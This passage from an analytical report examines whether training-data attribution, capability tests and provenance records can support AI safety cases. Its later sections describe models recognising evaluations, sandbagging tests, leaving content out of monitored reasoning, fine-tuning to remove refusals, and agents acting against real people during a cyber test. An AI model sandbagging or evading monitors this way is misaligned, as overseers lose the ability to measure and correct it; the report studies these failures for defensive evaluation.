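An influence function estimates the result of this test without retraining. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over the corpus. At a minimum, the slope of J is zero in every direction. Now give one document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on that document. The best weights shift by a small amount Δ, and the slope at the new minimum must again be zero. For a small shift, that condition is approximately

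HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

Let f be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer to a question. It changes by its own slope times the shift:

change in f ≈ −ε ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).

Deleting one of N documents corresponds to ε = −1/N.

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on the document changes with each weight, and therefore which way training on the document moves the model. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average loss curves, and therefore how tightly the rest of the corpus constrains the weights. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift larger where the other documents constrain the weights less. The gradient ∇f measures how the answer changes with each weight. For example, with a single weight, a document gradient of −2, a curvature of 4 and ε = 0.01, the weight increases by 0.005. If the answer's slope is 3, f rises by 0.015.

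Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of the largest model would have 52 billion rows and as many columns, so they approximated it with a method called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. They also left out the model's attention layers.

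The formula assumes that training reached a single best set of weights. Developers usually stop earlier, and many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced the Hessian with a related matrix and added a constant, called damping, so that the inverse always exists. The result estimates only how the finished weights would move if someone adjusted them to fit the document while keeping them close to their current values. The researchers checked their estimates against that adjustment, on models of up to 810 million parameters, but did not compare them with retraining. They expect the method to miss larger reorganisations, such as those that may occur when a model acquires a new skill.

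Even with these shortcuts, the method requires computing a gradient for every document it considers. Grosse and colleagues scanned about 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or around 5 billion tokens, only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Predicting retrained models

Later methods tried to search more text or to predict the effects of retraining more accurately, but so far no method does both. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score, which is now the usual measure of accuracy. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, perhaps hundreds of times. They then rank the retrained models by performance on a test example and compare that ranking with the one the attribution method predicted. A score of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means the method has no predictive value.

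TRAK treats the model as if its output depended linearly on its weights, and uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. With a hundredth to a thousandth of the compute, it matched methods that retrain thousands of models, but the largest language model in the paper had 300 million parameters. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) later found that too much compression can stop TRAK from reliably identifying influential examples.

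*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, the first of these methods to search a whole pretraining corpus for a fairly large model. The model had 8 billion parameters, and the corpus had 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. TrackStar stores 65,536 numbers for each passage (87 terabytes in total) and compares them with the corresponding numbers for a question. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each passage TrackStar had found and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

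OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses text matching instead of gradients. It looks for stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them. Because the index sorts the text in advance, searching all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 takes about four and a half seconds. But shared wording is not evidence that a document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to read it that way. The search also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a program was enough to make OLMoTrace miss the true source of longer snippets, so it would be a poor way to trace exploit code.

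The most accurate method is *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). It works backwards through all the small updates made during training and calculates how the final output would have changed if each example had been given slightly more or less weight, without approximating the Hessian. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the examples used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter model, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the real results, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Its predictions became less accurate as the researchers deleted more examples, up to 20%.

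In *Bergson*, which describes EleutherAI's attribution software, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and retrained 400 times. The last column of the table below gives the results. The other columns show the largest scale at which researchers have used each method in the work described here.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Text searched (tokens) | Rank correlation with retraining |
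|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | 32 billion | 4.6 trillion | Makes no prediction |
| TrackStar | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.18 |
| EK-FAC | 52 billion | about 5 billion | 0.26 |
| MAGIC | 7 billion | 130 million | 0.98 |

The more text a method has searched, the less accurately it predicts what deleting that text would do. The comparison probably favours MAGIC somewhat, because MAGIC predicts a single training run with fixed randomness, which the other methods were not designed to do. All the scores come from a model of about 125 million parameters, so they are a weak guide to larger models. Still, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) are similarly pessimistic about the methods that need less compute. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests.

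MAGIC is expensive because each question costs three to five times as much as the original training. A developer can reduce the number of questions by asking about the average score on a whole quiz instead of each answer. At the prices used earlier, pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $90,000, so tracing one quiz score through all of its pretraining would cost $270,000 to $450,000. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the same question would cost $300 million to $500 million. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) estimate the answers to many questions from a few backward passes, each covering a mixture of questions. They tested this method on a 92-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories.

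### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang and colleagues found that the documents that most influence a model's recall of a fact are often not the ones that state it. They compared TrackStar with BM25, an old keyword-search formula that gives extra weight to rare words and uses no information about the model. BM25 put a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. Yet one training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much as one on BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar chose also had more effect than sentences the researchers already knew to state the fact.

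Some of the passages TrackStar retrieves help a model guess an answer. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California, and it may have strengthened the model's association between the name and Ethiopia. Other results looked like noise. The top passage for a question about the city where Cadillac began was an advertisement for a comedy podcast.

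The way researchers measure influence may exaggerate this gap. Once a model predicts a fact confidently, a document stating that fact has a small gradient at the end of training, even if the model first learned the fact from it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual gradient for a token equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the token's negative log-odds, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. The usual gradient therefore approaches zero as p approaches 1.

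Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10%, and the success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the questions reduced TRAK's success rate to nearly zero. Only a few tokens in each document contained the evidence, so averaging over the whole document obscured it. Switching to log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

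The switch to log-odds also helped on an older set of real facts, where the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the corrected one. The largest fall was 46%, using EK-FAC with both changes, and even then the model kept much of what the researchers were trying to remove.

A developer who filters training data has reason to search it in more than one way. Keyword search is better at finding a page that spells out a dangerous method, while influence methods may find pages that nobody would have thought to search for. Chang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of result overlap more as models improve, which is mildly encouraging for work on larger models.

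### Attribution on bioweapons-related text

Quirke and colleagues provide the most direct test on hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues had used in their attack. They then used MAGIC to estimate how much each token had helped the model on WMDP-Bio. To check the estimates, they deleted the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retrained the model. Its loss on WMDP-Bio rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they deleted a random 10%.

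The estimates are clearly informative, since the effect was about 21 times as large. But the effect was small in absolute terms, as a rise of 0.062 in loss means that the typical probability of a right answer fell by about 6%. Most of the papers' text was still in the training data, and the model apparently learned much the same things from it. The test was also easier than the problem a developer faces, because the researchers had added the hazardous papers themselves. A developer has to find perhaps a few million hazardous tokens among trillions, and nobody has published a demonstration of that.

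Attempts to trace bad behaviour have had similar results. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the source of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by a third but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common words and stray tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and suppressed only about 2% of the tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

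Attribution has done better on small fine-tuning datasets. Quirke and colleagues report that their software helped find the examples behind emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Filtering out those examples worked at least as well as using a leading classifier of harmful text. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports tracing such examples successfully, but simpler filters did about as well with roughly a tenth of the computation. A developer who already knows what kind of text to look for may therefore gain little from attribution.

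### The argument from silence

Suppose a developer runs an attribution method, reads the thousand top-ranked documents and finds nothing dangerous. For several reasons, this doesn't show that the corpus contains no source for the ability.

Attribution ranks only the documents it searches. The 5 billion tokens that Grosse and colleagues scanned would be about one token in 3,000 of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Even a full search would miss anything absent from the record, such as the trade magazines in the safe example. MAGIC requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest way to achieve this is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the method then can't account for anything the model saw before that point.

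The ranking doesn't show whether a document is missing, because some document always ranks first, even if it is irrelevant. Adding up the scores of all the recorded documents doesn't show whether they account for the whole ability either. The scores estimate the effects of small changes, and deleting everything that supports an ability is a large change. Matlin and colleagues point out that the sum of document scores does not equal the effect of the group.

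A low score can also mean either that a document taught the model nothing or that many others taught the same thing. Grosse and colleagues plotted the influence of individual passages for eight prompts and found none that raised the log-probability of the answer by at least 1, and few that raised it by at least 0.1. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many passages together. If 10,000 harmless documents each raised the log-probability of a dangerous answer by 0.0005, and the effects added up, the total increase of 5 would raise the answer's probability from 0.5% to 74%. A reviewer could read them all without finding anything objectionable.

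Critics of premise 3 expect this last case, because if a model worked out a method from textbooks, attribution would trace it back to those textbooks. A list of harmless documents could therefore mean either that the model derived the method from permitted material or that the search missed the document that explained it.

Attribution is also hard to use in an inability argument because the developer is claiming that the model can't do something, which leaves no ability to trace. The formula still works in principle, since even a model that lacks the knowledge gives the right answer some small probability. But Matlin and colleagues list near-chance accuracy among the conditions that limit attribution. The method therefore works better on a model that has already failed its safety test than on one whose safety the developer wants to prove.

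Attribution can't trace dangerous knowledge to its original source when a model learned it from synthetic data. If a teacher model wrote a dangerous detail into a tutorial, even a perfect attribution method would find only the tutorial, not where the teacher learned the detail. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that identifies the teacher from recurring sentence patterns in the student model's writing. The method still worked on models that had gone through further training after distillation, but it doesn't identify the teacher's own sources.

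Good records of where training examples came from would help trace dangerous knowledge, but they don't by themselves show which examples a behaviour depends on. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models for tabular data, trained entirely on examples from a program that recorded how it made each one. The examples that the records linked to a behaviour were not always the ones whose removal changed it. Attribution software also tends not to use such records. *Traceprop* (2026) lists about eight existing tools and reports that none connects to provenance records.

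### Repairing a filter after a failed test

None of these objections matters much to a developer who knows that the filter has failed and wants to fix it. Suppose a model trained on filtered data does unexpectedly well on a virology quiz. The developer uses attribution to rank the training documents by their influence on the average quiz score, then gives the top few thousand to experts. Most will be irrelevant or harmless, but if a few dozen are lecture notes that describe pathogens by outdated names, the developer has found a kind of document that the filter misses. The experts can label those documents, and the developer can retrain the classifier on them and search the whole corpus again. Attribution has to find only some of the lecture notes, because the retrained classifier can look for the rest.

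Matlin and colleagues recommend this kind of use more generally. They argue that attribution should look for a property of the data that a filter can then detect with little compute, and that developers should test the new filter on text not used to discover that property. They also argue that the filter should outperform simpler data-selection methods given the same total budget, including what is spent on attribution. They report no new experiments, so how often it would do so is unknown.

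The repair still needs to be tested by retraining, which could be done with smaller models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changes in training data affect small and large models in consistent ways, which helps when comparing two versions of a filter. But results from small models may not always carry over, since in the translation experiments on PaLM, removing the same text hurt the small model far more than the large one.

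Later training stages are the most practical place to start, because they use less data and the developer can save the intermediate copies of the model that MAGIC needs. Moonshot could try this on Kimi K3.1 Pro to find out why the model still wrote exploits so well after the company removed security material from its later training stages. The software that Quirke and colleagues describe can handle tasks that have a score instead of a fixed right answer. It samples several attempts and weights each by its reward, so Moonshot could use it to trace success at writing exploits. If security write-ups were among the most influential mid-training documents, that would mean the filter had missed them, while ordinary debugging exercises would suggest that the ability came from general programming practice. If nothing stood out, the ability might have come from pretraining, but that conclusion would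 again rest on an absence of evidence.

A developer would have to be careful with the results, because a list of the passages that most improve a model's knowledge of bioweapons is also a good training set for someone who wants to restore that knowledge. Matlin and colleagues warn that such maps could help people concentrate harmful skills in a model, and Quirke and colleagues did not release the final artifacts of their experiment.

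## Whether tests of the finished model can replace knowledge of its data

On one view, a safety case should rest on what the finished model can do, whatever its training data contained. If tests can establish that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer doesn't need to trace that ability to a source in the data. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case of this kind. It lists capabilities the model must not have, called red lines, and offers evidence that the model lacks them.

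Tests can cover several premises at once. If a model still can't open the safe after evaluators have tried hard to get it to, it didn't learn the method from an unrecorded magazine, a missed forum thread or any other source. Evaluators can also give the model documents and search tools, which covers part of premise 5. But they have to choose the right tasks and draw out the model's best performance, and they can fail at either without anyone noticing.

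### From a top claim to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole structure of an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking capabilities. The template links claims to evidence through explicit arguments and lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. None of its claims is about the training data.

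The top claim in Goemans and colleagues' safety case is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They state it in words rather than as a numerical limit because they don't think anyone can yet reliably connect test results to such a limit. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can list the novel attacks in advance, so the developer commits to watching for them and taking the model offline in an emergency. Developers can't take an open-weight model offline, so they have to anticipate more in its safety case.

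For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer tests at least the easiest of the dangerous risk models, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything worse.

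Evaluators then use proxy tasks in place of the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in finding a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. To set the threshold, evaluators measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The model must not raise non-experts to the apprentices' level. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly.

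The last step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to match a sophisticated attacker by refining the prompts, adding tools and fine-tuning the model until further effort brings little gain. Even then, a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators don't have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a cautious threshold to allow for this.

A model's failure at easy attacks now seems to be weaker evidence that it will fail at hard ones than it did in 2024. Kimi K3 failed to achieve code execution on any browser flaw in the government tests, yet it once completed an attack on a simulated company network. AI models don't reliably gain abilities in the order that people would find the tasks difficult, so a developer who ranks tasks by human difficulty may test the wrong ones.

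As models improve, developers can also no longer claim simply that a model lacks a dangerous capability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Tests can then support an inability argument only about new weapons, and other safeguards have to address the risk from known ones.

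### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss-120b for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, before releasing the model in August 2025, but did not rely on the filter when judging the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to train the most dangerous versions of the model that a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could produce.

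The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology questions and web browsing, and another on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but scored about the same as o3 on a set of outside tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

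The hacking version barely improved. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that neither version reached the High level.

The study also includes a rare check on the data measures. Besides filtering gpt-oss's training data, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Its closed model o4-mini had about the same general ability but had not undergone the same reduction, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to be better at biology. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, as they had done with gpt-oss, and compared the two. Gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with its general ability, so the tests could not detect any effect of the reduction.

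This doesn't show that removing hazardous documents is useless. The comparison involved halving broad biology datasets, which leaves plenty to learn from, and the two models differed in other ways too. Wallace and colleagues also conclude that an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting biology data back, but they did not try it. Their worst case left out training the model on the documents that the filter removed, which is the attack most directly relevant to the filter. They acknowledge that this might have produced further gains.

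So OpenAI's conclusion rests on the tests and would stand even if the filter had done nothing. It applies to the attacks that OpenAI could mount in 2025. The weights are still available, and the methods and data for training them have had more than a year to improve.

### Measuring what the filter took away

A developer can check whether a filter worked with more direct measures than task scores. The simplest is the model's loss on hazardous text that was certainly not in the training data. Experts have to write such text or keep it locked away. For comparison, the developer also needs to know how well a model of the same general ability would predict the text without having learned the subject.

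A high loss proves only that the model predicts those passages badly, and a small change in the average loss can hide a large change in knowledge. Suppose a procedure of 1,000 tokens contains ten that only someone who knows the method could fill in. If training raises the model's probability for each of those ten from 1% to 90%, the loss on each falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.045. Evaluators should therefore score the critical tokens separately, which requires an expert to mark them first.

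A model trained the same way on unfiltered data, like those in the filtering experiments, provides a better reference value. But making one requires a second training run and produces the dangerous model that the filter was meant to avoid. If the filtered model does much worse than the unfiltered one only on tests of the dangerous capability, the filter reduced that capability. What remains may still be dangerous, as it was in Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

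The twin also sets the target for measuring relearning cost, the amount of further training a filtered model needs to reach the twin's level. The measurement also requires a good attack dataset and a serious search for the cheapest attack. The result is in units that a safety case can use, such as dollars. For example, restoring the largest filtered protein model cost $80 or less.

If an attack restores a dangerous capability for $10,000, the true cost of relearning it is at most $10,000, and somebody may later find a cheaper attack. If the attack fails, the developer learns only that this attack doesn't work at this price. A safety case can therefore report a high relearning cost as the result of a particular search, stating the methods, data and budget used, but not as a guaranteed minimum.

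Further training can also show whether knowledge is missing from a model or only suppressed. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, training on ordinary Wikipedia text disabled circuit breaking. That text can hardly have taught the models about bioweapons, so they must already have had the knowledge.

### Was this document in the corpus?

Outsiders who can't see a corpus sometimes try to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular document, usually by checking whether the model predicts that document unexpectedly well. It works best when a model has trained on a small dataset many times. A large language model may train on a document only once among trillions of tokens, which leaves hardly any trace, and membership tests on such models often do little better than guessing. Near copies make membership even harder to determine,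 since a model can predict a removed thread well if it trained on other pages that quote it.

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many documents. Suppose documents the model trained on score 0.02 standard deviations higher on average than other documents. A guess based on one document would be right about 50.4% of the time. With 40,000 documents of each kind, the difference between the two averages would be nearly three times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence. With 300 of each, the difference would be a quarter of its standard error, too small to tell from noise.

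This method could suit a publisher who suspects that a developer used its whole archive. It suits hazardous content much less, because there may be only a few hundred documents that explain a given dangerous technique. The test also needs comparison documents that were certainly not in the corpus but otherwise resemble the suspected ones. If they are newer, for example, the test may detect the difference in date.

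Neither method measures ability. A model may have trained on a document without retaining it, or learned the same facts from a paraphrase. A positive result is still useful to a reviewer because it contradicts a developer's claim to have removed the document.

### 668 obscure proteins

In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Xinming Tu (2026) looked for a whole kind of training data instead of particular documents. Some language models had begun to do well at protein tasks, and Tu wanted to know whether they had learned from sequence databases or only from what people write about proteins. Testing models on famous proteins can't distinguish the two, because many papers print those sequences and most leading models can recite them.

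Tu therefore chose 668 proteins from 167 families of unknown function in bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. No family has a solved structure or more than three papers about it, and none of the proteins has a close relative in UniProt, a large public database. At each of five points in every protein, Tu gave the model the preceding sequence and asked for the next ten amino acids, but scored only the first.

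He then repeated the test on a shuffled copy of each protein. Shuffling keeps the amino acids but destroys their order, so a model that uses only how common each amino acid is should do equally well on both. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. The table compares this gap with those of other Claude models, of protein language models and of the 14 models from other developers that Tu tested.

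| Model | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B (protein model) | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B (protein model) | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.6 |
| ESM-2 650M (protein model) | 7.0 |
| Highest of 14 models from other developers | 2.9 |

Tu concluded that Anthropic's latest models had trained on protein sequences at scale. His other results support this. The Claude models did better on larger families, as protein language models do, and they succeeded even in families with no papers about them. In an update on 18 November, Tu added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the training cutoff, and that had no earlier relative sharing half or more of their sequence. The latest Claude models could predict them too. They can't have memorised these proteins, so they must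 have learned patterns that carry over from one protein to another.

The inference is persuasive because it is hard to see where else a model could learn the amino acid sequences of proteins that almost nobody writes about. But the probe doesn't identify the database or the training stage. All 668 proteins come from bacteria and archaea, so the result is also compatible with a filter that removed every virus from the training data, the filter that would matter most for bioweapons. Maiwald and colleagues' experiments show that a protein model can train on everything except viruses and remain much worse at them.

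### Why absence is harder to show

Tu is suitably careful to report only "no sign" of such training in the other developers' models. ESM-2 was trained only on protein sequences, yet its gap in this test is just 7.0 points. ESM-2 normally sees the sequence on both sides of a missing amino acid, and when Tu supplied both sides, the gap rose to 34.6 points. A reviewer who took any gap below ten points as proof of absence would have wrongly concluded from the first result that ESM-2 had not trained on proteins.

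Shuffling guards against false alarms, since a model that has learned nothing about the order of amino acids should show no gap. But it doesn't measure how often the probe misses knowledge the model has. The model may have learned the material in another format or in too small a quantity, or the prompt may not bring it out. Suppose a probe detects 70% of the models that trained on some material and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that a model trained on the material, a positive result raises it to about 99%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 23%.

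Evaluators usually don't have the 70% figure. A developer could estimate it by training copies of the model on known, increasing amounts of the material and finding the smallest amount that the probe detects. A negative result would then support a claim such as "fewer than a million tokens of this kind". The claim would hold only for material that resembles the sample, which is a serious limit if the worry is a hazard nobody has thought of.

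### When a model recognises the test

Most of these tests also assume that the model does its best. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Models have since become much better at noticing tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

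AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports those findings, along with others that go beyond test recognition. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The full technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these changes came faster than the institute had anticipated.

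One of the main ways to catch a model sandbagging is to read its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that much of what people know about sandbagging comes from doing this. The method is weaker against a model that can solve a hard problem without writing anything down, because such a model could presumably also decide to fail without writing that down.

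*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily fail it on purpose, and most of the evidence about behaviour concerns conduct rather than deliberate failure. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a choice it made. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. In a small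 experiment that its author calls very tentative, Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment measured agents' behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found almost no such difference in Fable 5.1.

A model's test results can depend on what the model has been told the test measures. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it was wrong.

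A model can hide bad conduct by behaving better in a test, but to hide an ability it has to give worse answers. There is much less evidence that models do the latter. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises a report in which the UK institute found that models could sometimes underperform deliberately ("sandbag") when prompted to, but had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. The summary dates from January, and several generations of models have appeared since. A reviewer now has reason to ask for evidence that a model is not sandbagging, but not to assume that it is.

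### Training the model to try

The most useful experiment on sandbagging is Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team built five models, two of which would deliberately do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. After 160 hours, without being allowed to train the models, it had classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. The sandbagging models were hard to spot because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural.

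Although detection failed, training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. This training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to tell them apart. They can train the model on a few correct answers, repeat the test and use the higher score.

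The amount of training data a model needs to reach a given score also helps to interpret the result. If the score rises sharply after training on one worked answer that doesn't contain the facts needed for the other questions, the model already knew those facts. If the model needs millions of tokens to reach the same score, it probably lacked them. This measure can therefore help to answer the sandbagging objection, provided that the evaluators record how the score rises from the first few examples onward.

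This is difficult to apply to weapons for two reasons. First, demonstrations of a different task did not restore performance, so the evaluators would need correct answers to something very close to the dangerous task. Second, the models in the game underperformed because of an artificial password lock, which the researchers caution may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model arrives at through reasoning.

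Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to look inside a model to counter the possibility that it recognizes tests without showing this in its reasoning. With a closed model, they need the developer's permission. Anyone can inspect and train an open-weight model, so outsiders are better able to check these models for sandbagging, but nobody can reverse their release.

Realistic testing has also become risky. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of them. It resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access. The agents had been given internet access because real attackers have it, so the safer tests may be less realistic.

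### Whether data and tests fail together

Combining evidence about the data with evidence from tests helps most if the two tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 10% chance of misleading a reviewer. If the failures are independent, both mislead the reviewer only 1% of the time. If the tests fail in half of the cases where the data evidence fails, that figure rises to 5%, so adding the tests only halves the risk.

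Sandbagging is a good reason to expect some independence between the evidence from tests and the evidence from training data. A model may hide an ability during a test, but it can't alter a corpus that the developer assembled before the model existed. Tests can also reveal knowledge that came from a document missing from the developer's records.

Data filtering and tests of the finished model can still fail for the same reason, and the most common may be that both rely on the same incomplete list of hazards. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter, the attack data and the quiz all drew on the same collection of biology papers. That was reasonable for testing whether a filter removes its targets. But if a safety case did the same, a dangerous method missing from the collection would get past the filter, and the quiz would not cover it.

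AI models can be another shared cause. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the systems that evaluated them. If related models also label the training data, write the test questions and grade the answers, one gap in their knowledge affects every stage. A model that misses the forum thread because it doesn't recognize the safe's nickname won't write a test question about the thread either. Sabotage by such a model is more speculative, but it would also mean that the tests were no longer independent of the data labels.

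A developer can make the evidence from data filtering and the evidence from testing more independent at moderate cost. One group of experts can list what the filter should remove, and another can write the tests without seeing that list. The developer can also use models from one family to label the data and models from a different family to grade the test answers.

Disagreement between the tests and the data records is also useful, but the right response depends on its direction. If the tests find a dangerous ability, no account of the data the developer removed can outweigh that result. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, solved most of Moonshot's exploit tasks. If the tests find no ability but the records show that a batch of hazardous documents got through the filter, the developer should suspect the tests and put more effort into elicitation. The developer can notice this second kind of disagreement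 only if the records exist.

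## Whether machine-kept records and random audits can replace human review

Machines will have to keep the records of how a corpus was built, because people no longer see most of the steps. Supporters of automated record-keeping argue that provenance can still be traced. They say software can log everything it does to every document, which few human curators would have the patience to do, and people can then check samples instead of reading everything.

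The argument requires that the record is true, meaning that the model trained on the listed data and nothing else (premise 1), and that the listed data is safe (premise 2). A true record can still list a weapons manual. Most of the technical progress so far has been on making records true. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which describes one system for doing so, warns in its review of earlier work that verifying training "is hollow without credible claims about the data".

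### One page's path through the record

Suppose a crawler saves a web page on the history of safes. Software computes the page's hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the page changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A filter then scores the page, and the record stores the filter's version, the score and the decision to keep the page. Next, a teacher model rewrites the page as a tutorial, and the record needs the teacher's name and version, the full prompt, and the hashes of both texts. The record then lists the sampling weights, which might show that the model trained on the tutorial three times. The last entry is the hash of the finished model's weights.

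*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a similar list that also includes the training code, software versions and random seeds. The developer digitally signs the entries and ties them to the hash of the released file, so nobody can attach a good record to a different model.

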